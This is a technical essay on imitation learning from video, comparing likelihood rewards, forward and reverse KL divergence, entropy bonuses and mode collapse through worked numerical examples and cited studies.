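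Friston's reply, that staying in the dark room may raise the divergence, is only partly right for a likelihood reward. Average surprise is KL(q‖p) + H(q), where q is the agent's distribution over videos and p is the expert's. Staying in the dark room reduces H(q) to zero, and the agent minimizes the sum, so it leaves only if the added divergence exceeds the entropy it saves. Suppose an expert sits in the dark room in a small share of the recordings and otherwise produces one of 1,000 equally probable videos of a busy life. Once the dark room's share exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, it is the mode, and the agent stays there even though the expert rarely does, because every other video is less probable.

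Thornton, the information theorist, worries that the theory becomes true by definition if it can assign an organism any expectations at all. A likelihood reward doesn't have this problem because the recordings determine the model's expectations. This also means that nobody can appeal to different expectations once the agent has settled in the dark.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) reply differently in *Curious Inferences*, arguing that leaving the room may raise prediction error now but lower it later, because the organism learns about the world. In their formal version, an organism that looks far enough ahead minimizes a quantity that includes a term rewarding information gain. VIPER's agents can't benefit this way because their video model is frozen, so exploring never improves its predictions.

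Millidge and colleagues later traced the information-seeking term to the entropy that a divergence objective maximizes. Maximizing likelihood alone lowers this entropy and so discourages gathering information. In the two-door case, opening door B reveals which of six rooms is there, a gain of ln 6 = 1.79 nats. The agent avoids a penalty of the same size by taking door A.

Sun and Firestone's *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* describes another proposed answer, in which organisms optimistically predict full stomachs and then act to make the prediction come true. The nearest equivalent for a video model is to fit it only to successful recordings. This can make videos of the dark room improbable, just as deleting the idle clips makes idling improbable in the cup example, but it does not restore variety among the remaining videos.

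### Inverse-probability scaling

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame collapse on expected return itself and not on poor exploration. They study tasks in which each attempt ends in one outcome and the reward arrives only then. In their simplified model, the agent holds an adjustable number z_i for each outcome i and chooses that outcome with a probability q_i proportional to e^(z_i). Training moves these numbers in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. The ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes then changes according to

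d/dt ln(q_i / q_j) = q_i a_i − q_j a_j

where the advantage a_i is the reward for outcome i minus the agent's current average reward. Because each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability, a common good outcome gains faster than a rare one that is just as good.

The equation allows negative rewards, so it applies to log-likelihoods if each whole video counts as an outcome. Suppose the agent in the cup example starts with the expert's exact distribution, which gives an average reward of −2.34. Standing still has an advantage of 0.73, and each way of fetching has an advantage of −0.18. The right-hand side is 0.20 × 0.73 + 0.08 × 0.18 = 0.16, so standing still immediately becomes more likely relative to every way of fetching, and the agent drifts away from the expert's distribution.

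Some of the paper's claims go further than this equation. Sinha and colleagues write that the more frequent of two outcomes pulls ahead even when their rewards are equal. This happens when there is also a worse outcome, but if all outcomes have equal rewards, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. Adding an entropy bonus equal to H(q) to a likelihood reward cancels the penalty in the central identity and makes matching the only optimum, whereas the paper describes entropy bonuses as merely opposing collapse.

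To fix this, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by the probability that the agent currently gives it. The reward then depends on the agent's probabilities, q, so the proof about fixed rewards no longer applies. If the rewards are non-negative and at least one is positive, the agent's probabilities converge to values proportional to the rewards. In practice, they estimate each outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in a group of attempts. They built this into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the other rewards in its group.

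One experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded outcomes, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. With ordinary GRPO, the agent reached both early in training but ended up at the outcome with 35 paths nearly every time. With the scaled version, it kept reaching both at similar rates. In another experiment, a small language model had to propose as many valid answers as possible to puzzles with several solutions. Scaling raised the share of valid answers it found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs and from 32% to 90% for structures made of blocks.

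The remedy fails if the reward is a log-probability, because log-probabilities are negative and dividing by a small probability makes the penalty much larger. For a perfect imitator in the cup example, the scaled reward is −1.61/0.20 = −8 for standing still and −2.53/0.08 = −32 for each way of fetching. The equations of Sinha and colleagues still have a balance point, with standing still at 6% and each way of fetching at 9.4%, but it is unstable. Any outcome above its balance share keeps growing. Standing still starts at 20%, so the imitator collapses into it.

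Adding a constant to make all the rewards positive restores convergence, but the result depends on the constant, and the recordings don't determine which one to use. The agent stands still 57% of the time when 2.6 is added to each log-likelihood, and 10% of the time when 10 is added.

In theory, the remedy works if the reward is the probability p(x) instead of its logarithm, and the agent's probabilities then converge to the expert's. Sinha and colleagues prove convergence using a quantity that never rises during training, which in this case is KL(p‖q) plus a constant. Their method therefore reduces the forward KL divergence, an average over the expert's videos, whereas the central identity contains the reverse KL divergence.

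This version has serious practical problems with real video. The probability of a long video can be as small as e^−673, and because it is a product over frames, it cannot be split into a sum of frame-by-frame rewards. Sinha and colleagues also say that their method does not directly apply to algorithms that learn to estimate future reward, such as VIPER's DreamerV3. Finally, counting outcomes only works if they repeat. In a group of 16 long videos, no two would be identical, so each would get an estimated probability of 1/16. The scaling would then multiply every reward by the same number, which would not change which behavior the rewards favor.

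## Reverse and forward divergence

The two KL divergences compare the same pair of distributions, but they average over different videos:

reverse: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

forward: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The reverse KL averages over the agent's videos, so it is large when the agent often does something the expert rarely does. The forward KL averages over the expert's videos, so it is large when the agent leaves out something the expert does.

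In the cup example, suppose an agent never stands still and uses the ten ways of fetching equally often. Its reverse KL is only 0.22, but its forward KL is infinite because the expert stands still a fifth of the time. Now suppose an agent copies the expert in 90% of its attempts and throws the cup on the floor in the other 10%. Its forward KL is only −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, but its reverse KL is infinite because the expert never throws the cup.

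The forward penalty for neglecting a behaviour has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. If the agent stands still in 1% of its attempts and otherwise fetches the cup in all ten ways equally, the forward KL is 0.43. If it stands still once in a million attempts, the forward KL is 2.26. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives the general rule. If a group of outcomes has a share a in the data and b in the model, the forward KL is at least

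a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

which goes to infinity as b approaches 0.

The forward KL is usually called "mass-covering" and the reverse KL "mode-seeking", labels that *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) traces to standard textbook accounts. They describe what happens when the agent cannot match the expert exactly.

### When the direction makes no difference

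Both divergences are zero only when q equals p, so an agent that can reproduce the expert distribution has the same optimum under either one. The results can differ only if the agent cannot reproduce p or training stops before the optimum.

The reverse and forward KL may have the same best policy even when the agent cannot produce some of the videos. Suppose the robot cannot reach the cup from the left but can produce the other ten videos in any proportions. The reverse KL is smallest when the robot keeps the expert's proportions among those ten, standing still 21.7% of the time and producing each of the other nine videos 8.7% of the time. The forward KL is infinite whatever the robot does, but if we drop the impossible video from the sum, the same proportions minimize the rest.

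The two divergences have different optima when the agent cannot set the probabilities of its videos independently, for example because its policy has few parameters or its motors are noisy. If the agent's body differs from the expert's, so that each of its videos looks slightly different from anything the expert could produce, both divergences are infinite for every policy. The fitted model p_θ keeps the reverse KL finite by giving every video some probability.

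Stopping early matters because the two divergences correct neglected behaviour at very different speeds. In the simplified model of Sinha and colleagues, training adjusts a number z_j for each outcome, and q_j is proportional to e^(z_j). *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) derives how each divergence changes with these numbers. In the notation used here,

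∂KL(p‖q)/∂z_j = q_j − p_j

∂KL(q‖p)/∂z_j = q_j [ln(q_j/p_j) − KL(q‖p)]

The factor q_j in the reverse expression makes the correction tiny for anything the agent rarely does. Suppose the expert goes left and right equally often, and the agent goes right once in 1,000 attempts. The slope for going right is −0.499 for the forward KL and −0.007 for the reverse KL, so the forward KL initially corrects the imbalance about 70 times as fast. An agent trained briefly on the reverse KL may appear to have settled on the left, even though the optimum is an even split.

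### Passing an obstacle

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who sometimes steers left of an obstacle and sometimes right. A learner that can only represent a single bell curve averages the two and drives into the obstacle.

Suppose the obstacle is at position 0. The expert passes on each side equally often, with positions drawn from Gaussians centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent's passing position follows a single Gaussian, whose centre and standard deviation it can choose.

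Minimizing the forward KL maximizes the average log-density that the agent's distribution assigns to the expert's positions. A Gaussian does this by matching the expert's mean and variance. The mean is 0 and the variance is 0.2² + 1² = 1.04, so the agent's positions are centered on the obstacle with a standard deviation of about 1.02. If the obstacle extends from −0.5 to 0.5, the agent hits it 38% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the expert.

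An agent that minimizes the reverse KL stays on one side, with a spread of about 0.2. Its density there is about twice the expert's, because the expert uses that side only half the time, so the divergence is about ln 2 = 0.69.

| Agent's passing position | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) | Average ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian at 0 with spread 1.02 | 3.71 | 0.94 | −5.15 |
| Gaussian at +1 with spread 0.2 | 0.69 | 24.3 | −0.50 |
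| Gaussian at +1, shrinking to a point | grows without limit | grows without limit | approaches 0.00 |
| Expert's own distribution | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

Likelihood alone favours the shrinking Gaussian. It gains half a nat by always passing at exactly +1, where the expert's density is highest, instead of varying around that point as the expert does.

If the expert went left 70% of the time and right 30%, the reverse KL would be 0.36 nats for an agent that settled on the left and 1.20 nats for one that settled on the right. But an agent that starts on the right may stay there, because every gradual route to the left passes through the obstacle, where the divergence is much higher. Ke and colleagues likewise note that the side the agent settles on depends on both its starting point and the expert's proportions.

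If the agent can use any distribution, minimizing either divergence leads to the expert's two bell curves. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this by fitting a target with several peaks. A single Gaussian showed the familiar contrast between the two directions, while a flexible distribution came close to the whole target under either. Rewarding likelihood alone still removes all of the expert's spread, as it did with Millidge and colleagues' two bell curves.

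"Mode seeking" refers to two different effects. Under the reverse KL, an agent too restricted to match both of the expert's modes drops one but keeps the natural variation within the other, and a more flexible policy removes the problem. Under likelihood alone, every agent, however flexible, collapses onto a peak of the expert distribution because the objective has no entropy term. *Explorative Modeling* (2026) describes the same tendency to collapse in a generative model trained in the reverse direction without an entropy bonus.

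The example treats passing the obstacle as one choice, but a robot makes many small movements. Random jitter might put the robot slightly to the left or right, and its policy could then steer it further in that direction. A policy that samples each movement from a single Gaussian can therefore produce videos of the robot passing on either side, so simple action distributions do not by themselves force an agent to pick one side.

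### The divergences behind imitation methods

Several established methods of imitation reduce one of these divergences, though they usually compare actions or states instead of whole videos.

Behaviour cloning minimizes the forward KL. Ke and colleagues show this by writing the probability of a trajectory as the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for expert and agent, so they cancel in the ratio. The only remaining term that depends on the agent is the average log-probability its policy assigns to the expert's actions, which behaviour cloning maximizes.

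Like Adversarial Motion Priors, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) takes its reward from a classifier, which it applies to state-action pairs. This reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's and the expert's distributions, which averages how far each one is from an equal mixture of the two. The divergence is always finite because the mixture gives some probability to everything that either distribution does.

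Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses the same kind of classifier but sets the reward to ln D − ln(1 − D), where D is the classifier's probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that with a perfect classifier this reward equals ln p − ln q, where p and q are now the frequencies of state-action pairs. The agent's average reward is then the negative of the reverse KL. The paper also proposes a forward-KL counterpart, FAIRL.

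| Method | What it compares | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Actions, in the expert's states | Forward KL |
| GAIL | State-action pairs | Jensen–Shannon |
| AIRL | State-action pairs | Reverse KL |
| FAIRL | State-action pairs | Forward KL |
| Likelihood reward | Videos | Reverse KL plus the agent's entropy |

GAIL normally also includes a bonus for the entropy of the agent's actions.

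### Ke and colleagues' small worlds

Ke and colleagues argue that an agent often needs only one of the expert's ways of doing a task, and that choosing one is safer than blending several. They tested this in environments small enough for them to calculate every divergence exactly.

In the simplest world, there are three actions, a, b and c, and the expert chooses a or b with equal probability. The learner has three policies to choose from: always a, always b, or a mixture that chooses a 28% of the time, b 28% and c 44%. The forward KL is infinite for either pure policy and 0.58 for the mixture, so minimizing it selects the mixture even though the expert never chooses c. Minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence also selects the mixture, with a value of 0.18 compared with 0.22 for a pure policy. The reverse KL is 0.69 for a pure policy and infinite for the mixture, so it is the only one of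 the three whose minimum is a pure policy.

A 3 × 3 grid with an undesirable square in the middle gave a similar result. Minimizing the reverse KL produced a policy that followed one of the expert's routes, while minimizing either of the other two divergences produced a policy that interpolated between the routes. Ke and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained policies by gradient descent instead of checking every one.

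These results depend on the restrictions. If the learner in the three-action world could choose a and b with equal probability, all three divergences would be zero for that policy, so minimizing any of them would select it.

Ke and colleagues also tried GAIL and a reverse-KL method on simulated bodies. The reverse-KL method scored higher on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and about the same on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d. But the expert in each case was a trained agent with only one way of moving, and the researchers had to mix in some of the true task reward to make training reliable. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how either method handles varied experts.

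### FAIRL and the direction of the reward

Ghasemipour and colleagues asked why adversarial methods beat behaviour cloning when demonstrations are few. One possible reason was that adversarial methods match the states the expert visits as well as the expert's actions in those states. Another was that behaviour cloning uses the forward KL. They designed FAIRL to separate the two explanations by matching states and actions with the forward KL.

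They trained experts on four simulated bodies and gave each learner 4, 16 or 32 recorded trajectories, each cut down to one step in 20. The table shows the average task reward over three training runs with 4 trajectories, when the learners always took their most probable action.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
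| AIRL | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

AIRL and FAIRL performed similarly, and both did far better than behaviour cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues report that with enough tuning either AIRL or FAIRL could beat the other. They conclude that matching the expert's states explains most of their advantage over behaviour cloning. They leave open whether the reverse KL is better for imitation, since testing this would require experts with several distinct ways of behaving.

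There is a reason to doubt that FAIRL tests the forward KL at all. Its reward for a state-action pair is

r = (p/q) ln(q/p)

Averaged over the agent's behaviour, this equals −KL(p‖q). However, a reinforcement learning update treats the reward as fixed while it changes the agent. Suppose the expert goes left and right equally often, and the agent goes left 60% of the time. FAIRL's reward is 0.15 for left and −0.28 for right, so the update makes the agent go left more often. AIRL's reward is −0.18 for left and 0.22 for right, so the update moves the agent towards the expert.

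A simpler reward, p/q, gives a training signal if it stays fixed during an update. In the same example it is 0.83 for left and 1.25 for right, so the update makes the agent go right more often. This update follows the slope of the forward KL exactly. Ghasemipour and colleagues considered p/q but rejected it because its average is 1 whatever the agent does, which seemed to leave no signal for training. Inverse-probability scaling produces the same reward when the original reward is the expert's probability.

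This calculation assumes a perfect classifier and a single choice. In the experiments, the agents also had an entropy bonus on their actions, and the researchers limited the classifier's output, which may explain why FAIRL worked anyway. Ghasemipour and colleagues still found it harder to tune than AIRL and suspect that the unusual shape of its reward was responsible.

Results from DAgger, an older method, also support their conclusion about states. DAgger trains on the expert's actions with the forward KL, but the expert chooses those actions for states that the learner itself has reached. With the same experts, it scored 8,418 on HalfCheetah and 6,978 on Ant, so a learner trained with the forward KL can avoid the poor results of behaviour cloning.

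### The forward KL without recorded actions

Behaviour cloning can use the forward KL because it knows the expert's actions. With video alone, the calculation requires ln q(x) for the expert's videos, which is the log-probability that the agent would have produced them. For each frame, this means adding up the ways in which the agent could have caused it:

q(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t) = Σ_a π(a | x_1, …, x_t) P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t, a)

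Here π is the agent's policy and P is the probability that action a leads to the next frame. This assumes that the earlier frames show everything relevant about the world.

The agent knows π but has to estimate P from experience. The estimate has to be accurate in the situations shown in the expert's videos, but the agent has little experience of them early in training. A small difference in lighting or robot shape can also make q(x) practically zero for every expert video, whatever the policy.

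Computing the reverse KL requires the expert's log-probability of the agent's videos, which the video model supplies directly. It also requires the entropy of the agent's videos. Estimating that entropy is a separate problem, but it does not require the probability that the agent would produce the expert's videos.

One workaround is to train a classifier on expert and agent images and use its output to estimate p/q, as the adversarial methods do. Using p/q as the reward then reduces the forward KL without requiring q(x) to be calculated. But an agent that has stopped going right produces no images of the right-hand side, so it never receives the large reward for them. An agent that goes right once in 1,000 attempts would receive a reward of 500 for that attempt and about 0.5 for each of the others, which makes learning very noisy.

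Another approximation, called state marginal matching, compares how often the agent and the expert visit each state, ignoring the order of the states. It needs no actions, and Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that it doesn't need an expert either. They defined target distributions with short programs and trained agents to match them under the reverse KL. A simulated point traced a figure of eight and a spiral, and a robot arm followed a wave around an imaginary cylinder. An arm also learned to push an object towards a goal, though much less well than agents can when trained on the task's own reward.

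f-IRL, a method published in 2020, also matches state distributions and can use the forward KL. It adjusts a reward function until an agent trained on that reward, with an entropy bonus, visits states as often as the expert does. The final reward can stay fixed and still be compatible with varied behaviour because the entropy bonus supplies the part of the objective that depends on q.

Matching states is a weaker aim than matching videos. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between state distributions cannot exceed the divergence between trajectory distributions, and it can be zero even when the trajectories differ. For example, a video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf contains the same images when played backwards, so an agent that matched only the images could take the cup off the shelf instead.

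### A divergence from a reference policy

Recent arguments about direction mostly concern language models, where the KL divergence usually has a different role. Training starts from an existing model, the reference policy π_ref. The new policy q earns a reward R(y) for each answer y and pays a penalty for moving away from the reference:

E_q[R(y)] − β KL(q‖π_ref)

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the optimal policy is

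G(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β)

and maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing KL(q‖G). The target is therefore G, a blend of the reference and the reward. In imitation by reverse KL, the target is the expert distribution itself.

The difference is easy to miss if the reference is the expert. Suppose the agent in the cup example starts as a perfect imitator, receives the likelihood reward ln p, and incurs a reverse-KL penalty for leaving the expert distribution. The penalty alone would keep the agent standing still 20% of the time, as the expert does. With the reward and a penalty weight of β = 1, the optimal agent's probabilities are proportional to p², and it stands still 38% of the time. With β = 0.1, it stands still 99.96% of the time.

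If the penalty is the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖q), the optimum is

G_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues derive this for finite rewards and a reference that gives some probability to a highest-reward answer. In the cup example, the agent stands still 42% of the time with β = 1 and 91% with β = 0.1. Neither direction preserves the expert's behaviour, though the forward penalty keeps much more of the fetching when β is small.

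With the inverse-probability scaling of Sinha and colleagues, the KL penalty is not needed to prevent collapse. It only sets the balance between the reference policy and a policy whose probabilities are proportional to the rewards.

### The dispute over direction

GX-Chen and colleagues contend that whether a policy keeps several good answers depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and much less on the direction of the KL. Their main result for the reverse penalty compares any two answers under the optimal policy:

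ln [G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

The result holds only if both answers have nonzero probability under the reference, the policy can represent any distribution, and training reaches the global optimum.

If two answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps them in the reference's proportions, whatever the value of β. If two answers are equally probable under the reference but their rewards differ by 0.1, a typical β of 0.001 makes the better one about 10^43 times as probable. The optimal policy then puts nearly all its probability on one answer, even with the reverse penalty and perfect optimization.

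*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero if the reference gives every answer some probability. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict the conclusion above. But the probability could still be tiny, such as 10^−43, so the proof doesn't show that anyone will ever see the answer.

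GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by training a language model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With this reward, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the original model was more likely to write. Their remedy raises the reward for good answers that are unlikely under the reference model, by just enough to offset the difference in probability. Many runs then produced the two numbers almost equally often, and variety improved under both reverse and forward divergence penalties.

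The collapse in this experiment is greater than their formula predicts. With equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the original model's proportions, so it should drop the 2s only if the original model hardly ever wrote them. The formula also cannot explain the runs that collapsed to 2. The training process must have contributed, perhaps because common outcomes tend to gain probability faster than rare ones.

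A later abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives the direction of the KL divergence a larger role. It states that the choice of penalty affects both the shape of the target distribution and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) also narrowed the title to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

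Other researchers adjust the direction of the KL divergence in practice. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in language models that solve reasoning problems to the reverse KL, and approximates the forward KL within each group of sampled answers. *SAGE* (2026) reviews several ways of loosening the constraint that keeps a model close to its reference model, including a switch from reverse to forward KL. It reports that these methods can raise the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, but often destabilize training or make a single attempt less reliable.

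*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, credits the reverse KL with preserving a model's breadth. In its illustration, a model has one peak for old knowledge and another for a new task. Training with the forward KL spreads the model out to cover the new target and takes probability away from the old peak, while training with the reverse KL moves only the new peak.

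These claims partly concern different situations. GX-Chen and colleagues' theory describes a flexible policy at its optimum, where both directions can be compatible with variety. Real training runs are finite, and the reverse KL corrects neglected behaviour slowly, so direction can matter in practice even when it wouldn't change what an ideal learner does. The cup example shows that direction can also matter at the optimum for a given β, although a larger β with the reverse penalty could have a similar effect to the forward penalty.

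Comparisons between the two are also hard to interpret because programs do not always optimize the penalty they are supposed to. GX-Chen and colleagues cite evidence that GRPO may have estimated the forward KL by accident when its designers meant to use the reverse. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, that GRPO usually calculates the penalty for each word or word fragment separately and ignores how an early choice changes later penalties. When they added those later penalties, the model solved more problems within 16 attempts and its answers stayed more varied, although the direction of the KL was the same.

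## Entropy bonuses: how much, and entropy of what

Maximizing likelihood makes an agent's videos less varied because the average log-likelihood equals −KL(q‖p) − H(q), so the agent gains by lowering H(q). An entropy bonus can cancel this effect if it is the right size and rewards the right entropy. A bonus that is too small leaves the agent near the mode, and one that is too large makes it act too randomly. If the bonus rewards the entropy of actions but the reward scores videos, there may be no size that works.

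### The best distribution at each temperature

The temperature, τ, is the weight on the entropy of the agent's whole videos:

J(q) = E_q[ln p] + τ H(q)

At τ = 0 this is pure likelihood, and at τ = 1 it is −KL(q‖p). To find the optimum at other temperatures, define a new distribution

q_τ(x) = p(x)^(1/τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x)^(1/τ) over all videos. It follows that ln p(x) = τ ln q_τ(x) + τ ln Z, and putting this into the objective gives

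J(q) = −τ KL(q‖q_τ) + τ ln Z

Only the divergence depends on the agent, and it is zero when q equals q_τ. The best q is therefore the expert's distribution raised to the power 1/τ and normalized. If the agent cannot produce q_τ, its best choice is the reachable distribution with the smallest reverse KL from q_τ.

In the cup example, standing still is 2.5 times as probable as any one way of fetching the cup. At τ = 0.5 the optimum squares the probabilities, so the ratio becomes 6.25. At τ = 2 it takes their square roots, so the ratio falls to 1.6.

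A high temperature also raises the probability of things the expert never does. Suppose the video model is slightly wrong and gives a probability of 10^−6 to each of 1,000 videos in which the robot flails its arm, or 0.1% in total. The optimal agent then behaves as follows:

| τ | Stands still | Fetches the cup | Flails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 0% |
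| 1 | 20% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 66% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% | 84% |

At low temperatures, the agent mostly stands still, because standing still is more probable than any one of the ten ways of fetching and their number matters little. The odds of fetching rather than standing still are 10 × 0.4^(1/τ), so the two are equally likely at about τ = 0.4. At high temperatures, the number of videos of each kind matters too much. The model makes a flailing video 80,000 times less probable than a given way of fetching, but at τ = 4 the agent produces it only 17 times less often. There are 100 times as many flailing videos as ways of fetching, so the agent flails about six times as often as it fetches.

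Success peaks at 82% near τ = 1.3, but there is no general reason to prefer that value. If the same 0.1% probability were split among a million flailing videos instead of a thousand, success at τ = 2 would drop from 66% to 8%. At τ = 1 it would still be 80%, because τ = 1 is the only temperature at which a group of videos keeps its total probability however many videos it contains.

The effective temperature also depends on how a program scales its reward. VIPER encodes each of its simplest frames as 64 codes. If a program averages the log-probabilities of the codes instead of summing them, the reward shrinks by a factor of 64, and an entropy weight of 1 acts like τ = 64. In the cup example, the agent would then fetch the cup about 1% of the time.

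### Small errors in long videos

The percentages in the table change gradually because the example has only about a thousand videos. They would change more sharply for long recordings. With the weighted coin from the earlier section, an optimal agent at τ = 0.5 would produce 692 heads in 1,000 flips on average, instead of 600, and nearly all its sequences would lie outside the expert's typical set.

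A spurious peak makes the problem much worse. Suppose the model gives the absurd video from the earlier section a probability of one in a million, but is otherwise a perfect model of the coin. At τ = 1, the agent produces this video once in a million attempts, which is harmless. At τ = 0.95, the optimum raises every probability to the power 1.053. This lowers the logarithm of the absurd video's weight from −13.8 to −14.5, but lowers the logarithm of the ordinary sequences' combined weight from 0 to −35.4. The absurd video is then about a billion times as likely as all the ordinary sequences combined.

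The optimal agent's behavior changes just as sharply when τ rises above 1. Suppose the robot could produce any of ten images at each of the 1,000 steps, and the model spreads a total probability of one in a million evenly over all 10^1000 possible videos. At τ = 1.05, the optimal agent would flail almost every time.

A real training run may never reach these optima, and a robot arm cannot produce arbitrary images. Still, the optima show that a roughly correct entropy weight may not be enough when videos are long and the model has small errors.

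### Actions, states and videos

The easiest entropy to reward is that of the agent's actions, because the agent knows the probability of each action it takes. State entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over different states, ignoring their order. The entropy in the central identity is neither of these. It is the entropy of whole videos, and it is related to action entropy by

video entropy = action entropy + environment's randomness − ambiguity about the actions

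The environment's randomness is the uncertainty about the next frame once the action is known, summed over the episode. The ambiguity is the uncertainty about the actions that remains after someone has watched the video. The equation comes from expanding the joint entropy of actions and frames in two ways with the chain rule.

Unless the last two terms happen to cancel, video entropy equals action entropy only if both terms are zero. This requires a deterministic environment in which different actions in the same situation lead to different frames. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) proves a version of this result for the entropy of the next state. It gives an example with three actions, two of which lead to the same place. An agent that picks each action a third of the time has the highest possible action entropy but ends up in that place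 two thirds of the time.

Redundant actions can badly skew the robot's behavior. Suppose the robot in the cup example has 90 motor commands that leave the arm where it is, perhaps by pressing it against a stop, and one command for each way of fetching. With an action-entropy bonus at τ = 1, each command gets a probability proportional to that of the video it produces. Because 90 commands produce the video of standing still, the robot stands still in 96% of its attempts, compared with the expert's 20%.

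To correct for this, Baram and colleagues train a network to guess the action from the states before and after it. The bonus for an action a is

ln [guessed probability of a / policy's probability of a]

If the outcome reveals the action, the guessed probability is 1 and the bonus is the usual −ln π(a). If the 90 commands look identical and the policy uses them equally, the network can assign each a probability of only 1/90, and the bonus treats them as a single action. The researchers tested the method in a grid of four rooms, where the agent starts at the bottom right, the goal is at the top left, and many of the available actions are copies of "right". They report that it was effective there and on Atari and simulated-body benchmarks. They leave out the environment's randomness, partly because it is hard to estimate and partly because they consider it undesirable for an agent that is meant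 to be in control.

State entropy can be high when video entropy is zero. A patrol robot that always follows the same loop through 100 positions, spending equal time at each, has the maximum state entropy of ln 100 = 4.61 but produces only one video. A bonus for state entropy should be paired with a reward for the log-density of individual states. More generally, the entropy and the likelihood must be computed over the same variable, or their sum is not a negative KL divergence.

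Video entropy is a poor measure of interesting variety because a flickering lamp can raise it as much as a new route to the cup. *SAGE* makes a similar distinction for language models, where rare words mostly reflect unusual phrasing rather than a different line of reasoning. At τ = 1, the flicker does no harm if the expert's recordings flicker in the same way, because the likelihood reward falls by exactly as much as the entropy bonus rises.

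### Two doors with an entropy bonus

In the two-door example, the expert takes door A 30% of the time, and door B leads at random to one of six rooms. The likelihood reward averages ln 0.30 for door A and ln(0.70/6) for door B. With an action-entropy bonus at τ = 1, the probability of each door is proportional to the exponential of its average reward:

q(A) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/6) = 72%

A bonus for video entropy adds ln 6 to the value of door B, because the six rooms make the agent's videos more varied. This exactly repays the penalty for not knowing which room comes next:

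q(A) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70) = 30%

Increasing the weight of the action bonus doesn't solve the problem, because the share of door A falls towards 50% but never below it. The correction for redundant actions also gives 72%, since the room shows which door the agent opened.

An action bonus would work if the reward came from the expert's actions instead of video. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a learner that imitates a teacher's policy. It uses the chain rule to show that the reverse KL between whole trajectories equals the sum of the divergences between the two policies' action distributions, averaged over the states the learner visits. The environment's probabilities cancel, as they do in behaviour cloning. The rewards for the two doors are then ln 0.30 and ln 0.70, and an action bonus at τ = 1 gives the expert's proportions.

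If the six rooms were not equally likely, the agent also could not match q_τ at temperatures other than 1, because that would require changing the rooms' relative frequencies, which it cannot do. At τ = 1 the target is the expert distribution itself, which an agent in the same environment can match by choosing as the expert does.

### Subtracting a model of the agent

Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, found a direct way to supply the missing entropy. Their method, FORM (Future Observation Reward Model), came two years before VIPER. It uses the return ln p(x) − ln q(x), whose average is −KL(q‖p), and splits it by the chain rule into one reward per step. In the simplest version, where each prediction depends only on the previous observation, the reward is

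r_t = ln p_θ(x_{t+1} | x_t) − ln q_φ(x_{t+1} | x_t)

The first model, p_θ, learns from the expert's recordings and then stays fixed. The second, q_φ, learns from the agent's recent experience and keeps learning as the agent changes. The p_θ term alone would be a likelihood reward, and the q_φ term rewards the agent for doing what it rarely does.

The second term depends on the policy, but treating it as fixed during an update causes no error here, unlike with FAIRL's reward. The ignored part of the slope is the average change in ln q(x) over the agent's own videos. This average equals the total change in the videos' probabilities, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1.

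If the agent takes door A 72% of the time, the reward for door A is ln(0.30/0.72) = −0.88. The reward for any room behind door B is ln(0.117/0.047) = 0.92. The six rooms divide both probabilities in that ratio by six, so they don't affect the reward. The agent shifts towards door B until it takes door A 30% of the time, when both rewards are zero.

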